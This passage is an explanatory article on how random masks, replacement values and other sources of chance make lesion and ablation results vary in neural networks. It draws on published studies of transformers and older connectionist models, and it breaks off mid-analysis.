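# Seed variance and the number of random draws needed in lesion and ablation studies of neural networks

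## What a random lesion is and where chance enters

A lesion study of a neural network damages part of a trained network and records what the network then does worse. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers assume that a brain region helps to produce a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes lesion studies of neural networks as using the same inference. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) traces the method's use in computing to the late 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice cut connections in a small reading network and saw errors like those of patients with acquired dyslexia. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the approach to later networks and found that they stored some of what they had learned redundantly, which made them somewhat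 robust to damage.

Lesioning a trained network means removing or corrupting a component, without retraining, to see what changes. Most papers now call this ablation. A component is any part that an experimenter can damage separately.

Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for an experiment in which researchers train a new network without some component and compare it with the full version. This retraining ablation tests what a network needs during training, while a lesion tests what the finished network uses, so the two can give different answers. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, tried both on DINO, a network that finds objects in images. They removed its content queries, the learned vectors from which it starts its search. Setting these to zero in a finished network changed the accuracy of the predicted boxes by only 0.02 percentage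 points. A network trained with the queries held at zero scored 81.08 percent on the same measure, against 81.63 percent for the full network. Hütten and colleagues conclude that the queries help early in training and that the finished network makes little use of them. However, a difference of half a point between two training runs could also be due to chance.

### The parts of a transformer

Much current lesion work is done on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 12 layers.

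Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first token takes from the second. The value matrix produces that information, and the output matrix writes the result back into the first token's vector. A layer runs several copies of this process in parallel, called attention heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). Each head computes its attention independently, so an experimenter can disable one and leave the others running.

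The feed-forward block processes each token separately, using thousands of units (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small). *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes a unit as one row of the up matrix, which determines what activates the unit, and one column of the down matrix, which determines what the unit adds when active. Many newer models have a third matrix, the gate, whose output scales each unit's signal by multiplying the up matrix's output. These models therefore have seven matrices per layer: query, key, value and output in attention, and gate, up and down in the feed-forward block.

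### The mask

Removing a whole matrix involves no chance. Removing a quarter of it does, unless the researcher has a reason to pick particular weights. The usual recipe has two ingredients. The severity s, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the component that the lesion removes on average. The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix W, and it lists what stays and what goes. The damaged matrix is

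W̃ = W ⊙ M, with each M_ij equal to 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 otherwise,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Every weight faces the same odds, whatever its size and whatever happens to its neighbours. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, use this formula, and Guest and colleagues give the same one for the older work, under the name connection severing.

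A computer draws the mask with a random generator, and the number that starts the generator is the mask seed. The same seed gives the same mask again; a new seed gives a new one. Each mask is one draw. Here are two draws for a 3-by-3 matrix at s = 1/3:

| | Intact W | Mask, seed 1 | Damaged, seed 1 | Mask, seed 2 | Damaged, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, −0.2, 0.4 |
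| Row 2 | −0.5, 1.1, 0.3 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, 1.1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.3 |
| Row 3 | 0.1, −0.7, 0.6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, −0.7, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Output for input (1, 1, 1) | 1.1, 0.9, 0.0 | | 1.3, 0.6, −0.1 | | 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 |

Seed 1 removed three small weights, and the output barely changed. Seed 2 removed four, including the two largest, and most of the original output was lost. In a real matrix, the number of weights removed hardly varies. With a million weights and s = 0.25, the average is 250,000, with a standard deviation of about 430. But each seed still removes a different set of weights.

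A mask can remove weights in groups as well as individually. Guest and colleagues describe unit ablation, in which one random decision removes all of a unit's outgoing connections. Hütten and colleagues zeroed strips of 32 neighbouring weights in the attention matrices, at levels from 5 to 50 percent, and drew 100 random configurations at each level. A condition is one setting of everything the experimenter chooses, such as model, layer, component and severity, so each of these levels, for one component of one model, is a condition. Draws are repetitions within a condition.

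Regardless of the seed, every entry of the mask is 1 when s = 0 and 0 when s = 1. At any severity in between, even the small matrix above has 512 possible masks.

Dropout, a technique for training neural networks, also zeroes values at random. According to PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation, it makes a new random choice every time data pass through the network, whereas a lesion keeps one mask for the whole test. Dropout also multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of zeroing, to preserve the average signal strength, while a lesion normally leaves the survivors unchanged. At a severity of 0.75, scaling would quadruple every remaining weight, and Roll and colleagues reject it because the experiment would then amplify the surviving weights as well as remove the others. Without scaling, a lesion weakens the matrix on average to (1 − s)W, by the same amount for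 every seed, and adds a distortion that depends on the seed.

### What takes the place of the removed part

Zero is only one possible filling for the gap. Many studies damage activations, the numbers that a component passes on while the network runs, and there the choice of filling, the replacement rule, matters a good deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. The main alternatives are:

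- the mean of the component's activation over some set of inputs;
- the activation from a different input, chosen at random (resampling) or built to differ only in the feature under study (a counterfactual);
- the original activation plus random noise;
- the constant that hurts the network least, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, find by numerical search.

Replacement values such as zero, the mean and the optimal constant add no randomness of their own once the researcher has fixed the inputs used to compute them. Resampling and noise do add randomness, and so does a counterfactual if constructing it involves a random choice, such as replacing the names in a sentence with others picked at random.

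Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect a lesion study is meant to measure. It can also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name, replacing the median component with the best constant had 11 percent of the effect of replacing it with zero and 33 percent of the effect of replacing it with its mean. So most of the measured effect of zeroing on this task came from spoofing.

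The difference between the effects of zeroing and mean replacement depends on the model. Zeroing removes a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean replacement removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). The two should therefore have the same effect when the average is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five model families with near-zero mean activations, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero.

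A random replacement value behaves much like a mask. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew one value per attention head and used it for both measurements they were comparing, to keep resampling noise out of the difference. This is sensible, but the result still depends on the values drawn.

### Seven places where chance enters

| Source of chance | What can differ between runs | When it plays no part |
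|---|---|---|
| Mask | Which weights or units go | At severity 0 or 1, or with hand-picked targets |
| Replacement value | What fills the gap | With zero, a mean or another constant |
| Prompts | Which inputs test the network | When the claim covers only those inputs |
| Text sampling | Which words the network produces | When the network always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) |
| Scorer | The verdict on the same text | When a fixed rule does the scoring |
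| Control components | Which random parts serve as the comparison | When the study has no random control |
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the training data, or both | Never: every network comes from some training run |

Six of these come from the experiment, and a researcher can redraw them on the same network, often in minutes. Redrawing the training seed means training another network, and the results can differ a lot. For example, three of the eight language models that Oskin trained from one recipe failed to converge.

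Variation across prompts is harder to classify, because the network determines how a component's effect depends on the input, while the experiment determines which inputs are tested. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small one input at a time. The effects varied so much between inputs of the same kind that the paper describes a component's effect as a random variable and not a fixed property. Similarly, in text sampling, the network supplies the probabilities and the experiment draws the words.

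Repeating the draw at one of these points does not reduce the noise from the others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking the same questions again averages out only the prediction noise. Similarly, running a thousand prompts through one lesioned network still samples only one mask.

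Readers need to know what varied to interpret a plus-or-minus figure. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 ± 6.8 percent. The 6.8 is the variation across four random subsamples of the problems. None of it comes from randomness in what was removed, because the lesion zeroed whole, chosen heads. Gong and colleagues separate these two sources of variation, using four prompt seeds to choose the test sentences and 20 separate draws for the random controls.

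### One damaged network, or lesions of this kind

Two statistics recur in everything that follows. Suppose that n independent draws in one condition give the results x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄. The standard deviation measures how far single draws typically lie from the mean:

SD = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

The standard error measures how far the mean itself is likely to lie from the value that endless draws would give:

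SE = SD / √n.

If five masks lower a model's accuracy by 4, 10, 7, 1 and 8 points, the mean loss is 6 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 and a standard error of about 1.6. With twenty masks, the standard deviation would probably stay near 3.5, because it measures how much the effects of such lesions vary, and more draws only improve the estimate. The standard error would fall to about 0.8. When each draw uses a different mask seed, the standard deviation is the between-seed spread.

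Which of the two figures matters depends on the study's question. If the question is what one particular damaged network does, the mask is part of the object under study and a single draw is enough. This is the case for an engineer who has deleted a particular set of weights and wants to ship the result. If the question is what lesions of this kind do on average, the mask is a sample from all the masks that could have been drawn, the target is the expected result over all of them, and one draw is one data point. Claims about what a component does are nearly always of the second kind. For example, "Damage to the key matrix makes the model repeat itself" is a claim about key matrices, even if the study used only one mask.

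Because a network is not linear, the behaviour of the average damaged matrix, (1 − s)W, need not equal the average behaviour of the damaged matrices. Testing the average matrix amounts to scaling all the weights down, the only one of the five kinds of damage surveyed by Guest and colleagues that involves no random draws. The evidence on how much the difference matters is mixed. Guest and colleagues cite earlier work by Bullinaria and Chater in which scaling was the least noisy approximation to the other kinds of damage in larger networks. But in Guest and colleagues' own simulations of a network that carries out everyday sequences of actions, scaling was the only kind that did not behave like the rest. For the other four kinds, they advise lesioning the network many times at each level of damage and averaging the results.

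## Why two random lesions of the same size do different damage

If some units matter more than others, the damage from a random lesion depends on which units the mask removes. How much the damage varies between masks depends on how evenly the units contribute to the network's performance. A simple model can quantify this relationship.

### An additive model

Suppose that a component has N units and that removing unit i alone costs w_i, for example in points of accuracy. Suppose also that costs add up, so that removing several units costs the sum of their separate costs. Let B_i be 1 if the mask removes unit i and 0 if it keeps it. The damage from one mask is then

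D = Σ B_i w_i.

Each B_i has mean s and variance s(1 − s). The mask treats every unit independently, so the variances add up, and

mean of D = s Σw_i,

variance of D = s(1 − s) Σw_i².

The mean depends only on the total cost. The variance depends on the squared costs, so it is larger when a few units carry most of the total. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread:

relative spread = √( (1 − s) / (s · N_eff) ), where N_eff = (Σw_i)² / Σw_i².

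N_eff is the effective number of units. It equals N when all units cost the same, and it falls towards 1 as a single unit comes to carry the whole cost. Here are two cases with 1,000 units and s = 0.25:

| How the cost is distributed | N_eff | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all 1,000 units | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Half on one unit, half shared by the other 999 | 4.0 | 87% |

In the second case, no actual lesion does damage close to the mean. If the total damage across all units is 100 points, the mean damage per lesion is 25 points. But three in four masks miss the important unit and do about 12.5 points of damage, while the rest include it and do about 62.5. The standard deviation within each group is only 0.7 points.

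The spread in damage also depends on lesion severity, s. It is largest in absolute terms at s = 0.5, but largest relative to the mean for weak lesions. If each removed component does equal damage, the spread is 14 percent of the mean at s = 0.05 and 1.8 percent at s = 0.75.

Removing units in groups increases the spread, because each group then acts as one large unit. With 1,000 equal units, masking in blocks of 32 reduces N_eff to about 31 and raises the relative spread at s = 0.25 from 5.5 to 31 percent.

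Some experimenters remove an exact number of units, sN, instead of making an independent choice for each. The variance is then

variance of D = s(1 − s) · N/(N − 1) · Σ(w_i − w̄)²,

where w̄ is the average cost. Only differences between the costs now count. With equal costs, the spread disappears altogether, because every mask does the same damage. With half the cost on one unit, it hardly changes, from 86.6 to 86.5 percent. Fixing the number removes the variation in how many units go, but not in which ones.

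The damage w_i from removing a unit can also be negative, since removal sometimes helps. In one of the networks that Guest and colleagues lesioned, between 43 and 54 percent of the weights in each matrix were positive, so cutting connections at random removed inhibition about as often as excitation. When positive and negative values of w_i cancel, Σw_i shrinks but Σw_i² does not, and N_eff can fall below 1. A lesion with almost no average effect can therefore still have large effects in single draws.

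### The spread in real networks

Lusch, Weholt and colleagues simulated brain injury in three image networks by zeroing a percentage of the weights (*Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, 2016). They chose a new random set of weights at each level of damage, and a heavier lesion sometimes did less harm than a lighter one. One network first misidentified a photograph of a green pepper at 12 percent damage but sometimes identified it correctly at higher levels.

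Accuracy varied considerably between masks that removed the same number of weights. Lusch and colleagues also removed weights in order of size to find the limits of this variation in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing the smallest 69.4 percent lowered accuracy only from 98.74 to 91.47 percent. The curve they fitted to their random lesions implies an average accuracy of about 17 percent when the same share of weights is removed. Removing larger weights generally did more damage, but weight size did not explain every case.

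For transformers, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed random sets of attention neurons, the individual numbers that attention heads pass to the output matrix. They used three seeds. At s = 0.5, the relative spread in the additive model is simply 1/√N_eff, so their results for zeroing half the neurons give a rough estimate of N_eff:

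| Network | Intact accuracy (%) | Accuracy with half zeroed (%) | Relative spread of the loss | Implied N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.05 | 48.03 ± 0.50 | 4% | 580 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.32 | 48.65 ± 2.54 | 8% | 160 |
| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73.04 | 48.69 ± 3.75 | 15% | 40 |

With only three seeds, these estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. But that error is too small to explain the gap between the estimates and the actual number of attention neurons, which ranges from about 9,000 to 131,000 across the networks. Either a small share of the neurons causes most of the damage when removed, or the damage from removing a group of neurons differs from the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In ViT, the choice of neurons also mattered more than the replacement rule. Replacing activations with zero, the mean or the most common value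 gave average accuracies within one point of each other, while the variation between seeds was 2.5 to 5.4 points.

Roll and colleagues tested the effect of the mask seed in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small language model, at a severity of 0.75. They drew five masks for each of four matrices (key, gate, up and down) in each of four layers, and compared simple features of the 1,600 responses, such as length and diversity. They then had another language model rate 480 responses, from three masks per matrix in two layers, for ten language symptoms. They judged the variance between seeds too large for this check to replace averaging over masks throughout the study.

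### Critical weights and units

Some language models contain a single weight that matters more than thousands of others. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Zeroing it cut average accuracy on a set of tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead left accuracy at 69.2 percent.

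This super weight is in the down matrix of an early layer. It amplifies an already large signal into an enormous activation at a fixed position. Because later layers only add to the token's vector, the activation persists through the whole network. Yu and colleagues found that removing the weight shrank the activation by 75 percent and made common words such as "the" much more probable. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42 percent of the lost quality, so the weight must also act in other ways.

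A random mask over that matrix removes the super weight with probability s. At a severity of 0.25, one mask in four destroys the model's ability to write, whatever else it removes. At 0.05, five masks would all miss the weight 77 percent of the time, and the experimenter would see a small average effect and a small spread. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues located are in down matrices. A mask over a key matrix cannot remove them, so two matrices in the same layer can have very different spreads between seeds.

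It is less clear how common such weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed between one and six weights at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In five other models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, they zeroed the two largest weights and found no measurable effect. The second group may still have critical weights, because a critical weight need not be the largest. Yu and colleagues found the super weight in Llama-7B by searching for spikes in activations, and it was not the largest weight.

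Larger parts can be critical too, and here models differ widely:

- Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, removed one channel, a single position in every token's vector, from LLaDA-8B. This model fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems fell from 83 percent to zero. Removing the strongest channel from Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture, cost 4 points.
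- *Sparse Neuron Ablation* compared two models that process images and text. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), removing five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7b collapse, while InstructBLIP needed at least 1,200.
- Qwen3-30B-A3B contains 6,144 experts, subnetworks of which only a few process each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of them makes its output repetitive and uninformative.

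The spread measured in one model is therefore a poor guide to the spread in another, even when both models have the same size and design.

### Backups and other interactions

The additive model also fails when the cost of removing one unit depends on whether another is still there. Take two units that together are worth 1 point of performance, and a mask with s = 0.25:

| How the two units work | Damage if one goes | Damage if both go | Mean damage | Relative spread |
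|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with half the work each | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 122% |
| In sequence, so that both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 113% |
| As backups, so that either is sufficient | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 387% |

Removing units that work in sequence does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, while removing units that back each other up does more. Damage also varies much more between random masks when units are backups, because most masks do nothing and a few do all the damage.

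Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found an extreme case of the second kind of interaction, in which neurons back each other up. They identified four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and tested removing every combination of them. Perplexity rose from 17.9 in the intact model to at most 18.5 with any one neuron removed, at most 24.9 with any three removed, and 1.59 million with all four removed. Adding up the four single-neuron increases predicts a perplexity of only 19.6 for removing all four.

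A mask that removes each neuron independently with probability s removes all four with probability s⁴. That is 1 in 256 at a severity of 0.25, 1 in 16 at 0.5 and almost 1 in 3 at 0.75. A small increase in severity can therefore make a rare collapse common. In practice, masks this large also remove many other neurons, so the network could collapse at a lower severity than this calculation suggests.

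Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate for a missing one. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. In one form, the Hydra effect, a later layer changes its output when an attention layer is disabled and partly compensates for it, without any retraining. Compensation reduces the measured damage from removing a single unit, so tests that remove one unit at a time can underestimate both the damage from large random lesions and how much that damage varies between lesions.

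However, the parts in a set can all seem necessary without compensating for one another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose joint removal makes a model's storytelling resemble aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier trained on patients' speech scored the stories. The search dropped heads from each removal set until it could drop no more while keeping the classifier's probability of aphasia above 0.5. Restoring any single head in a final set therefore brought the probability to 0.5 or below, and this would have happened even if the heads' effects were purely additive.

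Interactions also limit what random removal can reveal. As a comparison for their critical neurons, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Perplexity, averaged over 10 trials, rose only gradually. One of these models has three critical neurons among more than 1.1 billion, by the paper's count, so a random set of 1,000 has about a 3 in a million chance of including any of them. The average therefore describes the effect of removing ordinary neurons and gives no information about the critical ones.

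### Types of damage

Guest and colleagues compared five ways of damaging a network: cutting single connections, removing whole units, adding noise to weights, adding noise to activations, and scaling all weights down. They wanted to know whether the type of damage changes which abilities fail.

Their first network links the names of objects to their visual features and verbal descriptions. They trained 20 copies on each of two sets of objects and lesioned every copy ten times at each level of damage, using four of the five methods. They then tested how well the networks named animals and artefacts, such as tools. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the area between the two accuracy curves. Positive values mean that the damaged networks named artefacts more accurately than animals, and negative values mean the reverse.

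| Type of damage | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Adding noise to weights | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removing units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Scaling weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The effect depended on the training data as well as the type of damage. For unit removal and scaling, its direction reversed between the two training sets. Guest and colleagues traced the difference to the number of features per animal, about 42 in the first set and 36 in the second. When they raised the number in the second set, the networks behaved like those trained on the first.

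They also trained one network on each of 20 versions of the second set. The area between the curves had a standard deviation of 0.006 when they cut connections and 0.017 when they removed units, although the average effect of removing units was smaller. This is consistent with removing weights in groups increasing the spread, but part of the variation must come from differences between the training sets.

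Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies of their second network, which carries out the everyday action sequences of making tea or coffee, and ran each copy 500 times per task. Mild damage mostly caused errors at the boundaries between subtasks, for example after adding sugar. Scaling was the exception among the five types of damage. The networks made no errors in making coffee until their weights fell below 0.88 of their original size, and none in making tea until they fell below 0.49. Below those thresholds, the networks left out steps. One likely reason the thresholds were so sharp is that scaling involves no chance, whereas random lesions of a given size push some draws over the threshold and not others, so the average changes gradually.

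### Random replacement values

Let g(a) be the average damage over the test inputs when the experimenter sets a component to a fixed value a. If the experimenter instead draws a random value A, the average damage varies from draw to draw with variance Var(g(A)).

A random value also does more damage on average than the best constant. Li and Janson prove that the best constant never does worse than a random replacement independent of the input, because the average damage over random values cannot be lower than the damage from the least harmful value. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the best constant had only 17.7 percent of the effect of resampling for the median component. Most of the effect of resampling therefore came from spoofing, as with zeroing, but the false information from resampling differs between draws.

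Using more prompts averages out the noise if each prompt gets its own random value. If all prompts share one value per component, as in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the variance of g(A) remains no matter how many prompts are used.

The additional spread from random replacement values can be hard to see next to the spread from the choice of neurons. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half of Mistral's attention neurons with values from random inputs, accuracy fell to between 18 and 27 percent, depending on the kind of input, compared with 48 percent when they set the neurons to zero. Variation between their three seeds was 0.3 to 1.3 points with random values and 0.5 points with zeroing. The random values therefore did far more damage without consistently increasing the spread, though three seeds are too few to measure the difference well.

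Studies that use random noise also have to choose how many samples to average. To rank neurons by sensitivity, Qin and colleagues added random noise to the input 100 times and averaged the changes in each neuron's activation. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of critical neurons they found fluctuated when they used few samples and settled at seven once they used more than 80. A study that uses noise to lesion the network, rather than to rank neurons, would need to check for itself how many samples are enough, because the damage may respond to noise much less smoothly than a single activation does.

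### How decoding and scoring change the spread

The same damage can look uniform or highly variable, depending on what a study measures. Greedy decoding hides any change that leaves the same token most probable. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74 percent after they removed one critical neuron and 46 percent after two, so greedy decoding would have given the same answer both times. After they removed a third, the probability fell to 0.0005 percent, and 30,697 tokens ranked above "Paris".

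Greedy decoding can also magnify small differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change in the network can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Two masks with nearly the same effect on the probabilities can therefore produce very different texts, and a scorer may find a symptom in only one of them.

Some symptoms come from the decoding method, not the lesion. *Language Impairment as a Lens* notes that plain greedy decoding makes base models, which have had no training in conversation, repeat themselves even when undamaged, so the study penalized repetition. Without a penalty, the count of repetitive answers could be near its maximum before the lesion, leaving little room for different masks to produce different counts.

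Multiple-choice tests often miss damage that appears in free text. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined questions that a language model could answer in both formats before pruning (removing weights to make a model smaller). After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from a list. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a four-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. A mask that hits these weights and one that misses them would therefore differ by a factor of more than 4,000 in perplexity but only about 13 points in accuracy.

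The spread between seeds also shrinks when accuracy is near its floor or ceiling. With half of ViT's attention neurons ablated, accuracy varied by several points between seeds. With 90 percent ablated, the seeds differed by less than half a point, because accuracy was at most 0.5 percent under every replacement rule and could hardly fall further.

Between the two limits, accuracy can fall steeply, so small differences in damage produce large differences in accuracy. In the digit network of Lusch and colleagues, the fitted curve is steepest at 38 percent damage, where removing another 1 percent of the weights lowers accuracy by about 1.9 points. At 5 percent damage, it lowers accuracy by about 0.5 points. The same variation in underlying damage would therefore produce almost four times as much variation in accuracy at 38 percent damage as at 5 percent.

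Perplexity has no upper limit, so one draw can dominate an average. If three masks give a perplexity of 20 and a fourth gives 1.6 million, the mean is about 400,000, which is far from all four values. Qin and colleagues measure damage as the logarithm of the ratio of the damaged model's perplexity to the intact model's, which reduces the influence of such extremes.

Ratios cause a related problem when the denominator is small. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) divides the effect of deleting particular directions from a model's activations by a baseline for each test pair. Some baselines were so close to zero that a few huge ratios distorted the averages. For the model Falcon3, the mean effect was negative although the median was 0.169, so the study reports medians. This is a sensible remedy when the division causes the extreme values, but medians can also hide real damage. If one mask in four hits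 a critical weight, the median will not reflect the damage from losing it.

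## Comparing the spread between seeds with the difference between components

Two masks over the same matrix can do different amounts of damage. A researcher comparing two matrices therefore needs to know how much the damage differs between masks over one matrix, as well as how much it differs between the matrices. Roll and colleagues measured both differences, so their study shows how much the choice of mask can affect such a comparison.

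### One mask per condition, many conditions

Roll and colleagues tested whether damage to attention causes different language problems from damage to the feed-forward block. They lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each: Llama 3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B, instruction-tuned versions of both, and Gemma-3-1B-IT. In every layer, they damaged each of the seven matrices separately at severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with the intact model as severity 0. They used one mask for each partial-lesion condition.

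Every lesioned model answered the same 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, adapted from a clinical test for people with aphasia. The tasks included describing a happy childhood memory, repeating a word exactly, and saying whether people cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked each of the lesioned models' 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as repetition, unclear meaning and drifting off topic.

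The symptom profile of a condition is the list of its 21 symptom rates, where each rate is the fraction of answers with that symptom. The profile distance between conditions x and y is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

d(x, y) = √( Σ(x_k − y_k)² ).

The five models have 90 layers in total, which gives 360 strata, one for each combination of layer and four severities. Within each stratum, Roll and colleagues subtracted the attention profile from the feed-forward profile. They averaged the 360 differences and measured the length of the result, which was 3.73 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). Unclear meaning contributed most to this difference, and was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions.

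If the two kinds of lesion had the same effects, the sign of each stratum's difference would be arbitrary. Roll and colleagues therefore flipped the signs at random many times and recalculated the distance each time. The flipped data gave a distance of 3.73 or more about 4 times in 10,000 (p = .0004).

The difference is reliable on average but small, about the size of the typical change from one severity level to the next (3.68 points). A classifier using one condition's profile at a time to distinguish attention lesions from feed-forward lesions in a model outside its training data reached a balanced accuracy of 55.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

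Using one mask per condition would be a serious weakness if the study compared only two conditions, but here 270 of the 360 strata contain partial lesions, each with its own masks. If one mask happens to cause a lot of repetition in one layer, that doesn't affect the masks in the next layer. The random parts of the differences are therefore unrelated and largely cancel in the average, provided the masks are independent. Roll and colleagues' released program derives a separate seed for each condition, but they ran the main sweep before they began logging mask seeds, and they mention fixing the seed across some comparisons. The random effects of any masks that several strata shared would cancel less well.

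Full ablation (severity 1) avoids the problem because it uses no random mask. In the 90 strata at that severity, the distance was 8.05 points (interval 4.45 to 14.46, p = .018). Chance differences between masks therefore cannot explain why attention and feed-forward lesions differ at full severity. But a full lesion also does more damage, so the increase from 3.73 to 8.05 does not measure how much noise the masks add.

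### Three checks with new masks

Roll and colleagues began their mask-seed checks on Gemma-3-1B-IT with a small one and then ran the two larger ones, all at a severity of 0.75:

| Matrices and layers | Masks per matrix and layer | Prompts | Measure | Distance between components | Distance between seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and gate, layer 10 | 5 | 8 | Surface features | – | – | – |
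| Key, gate, up and down, layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 5 | 20 | Surface features | 2.51 | 2.42 | 1.04 |
| Key, gate, up and down, layers 5 and 10 | 3 | 20 | Ten symptoms | 0.173 | 0.135 | 1.27 |

The distance between components is the average distance between the key matrix and a feed-forward matrix in the same layer, lesioned with the same seed. The distance between seeds is the average distance between two masks over the same matrix in the same layer. Roll and colleagues rescaled each surface feature, such as length, to a standard deviation of 1 before combining them. Symptom distances are in rates, so 0.173 means 17.3 percentage points.

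The small check already showed that matrices can differ in how much the mask matters. Answers had nearly the same average length after gate lesions (16.80) as after key lesions (17.23), but the standard deviation between masks was 2.79 for the gate and 0.74 for the key.

In the second check, two masks over one matrix were almost as far apart as masks over two different matrices. The third check separated the matrices better, mainly because of two of its six contrasts (three pairs of feed-forward matrices in each of two layers). The key and gate matrices were 0.218 apart in layer 5, and the key and down matrices were 0.249 apart in layer 10. The other four contrasts must average about 0.143, only slightly more than the 0.135 between two masks over the same matrix.

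Roll and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single extreme mask created the contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions, and that surface features separate the two only weakly when different masks are used. They did not repeat the full analysis with new seeds, which they say was not feasible. Their checks cover one model, one partial severity and one of the four attention matrices, so their statement elsewhere in the paper that the results "did not depend critically on the choice of seed" is too strong.

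### Why noisy profiles look too far apart

Even with a ratio of 1.04, the real difference between components is much smaller than the spread between seeds, because noise increases the measured distances.

Let μ_X be the average profile over all possible masks of matrix X, and let x = μ_X + e_X be the profile from one mask, where e_X is that mask's random deviation. Define y in the same way for matrix Y. If the deviations are independent and average zero, the expected squared distance is

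E‖x − y‖² = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + E‖e_X‖² + E‖e_Y‖².

The first term on the right is the true squared distance and the other two are noise. For two masks over the same matrix, the true distance is zero, and only noise remains:

E‖x − x′‖² = 2E‖e_X‖².

If both matrices have the same spread, the noise is the same in both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives

true squared distance = squared distance between components − squared distance between seeds.

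Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) derives the same result, that the expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus the variance of the measured difference. According to *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016), the measured distance exceeds zero even when the true distance is zero, which makes distances, and especially their ratios, hard to compare between brain regions with different noise levels. Matrices with different spreads between masks are hard to compare for the same reason.

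Applying the subtraction to the two larger checks gives rough estimates of the true distances:

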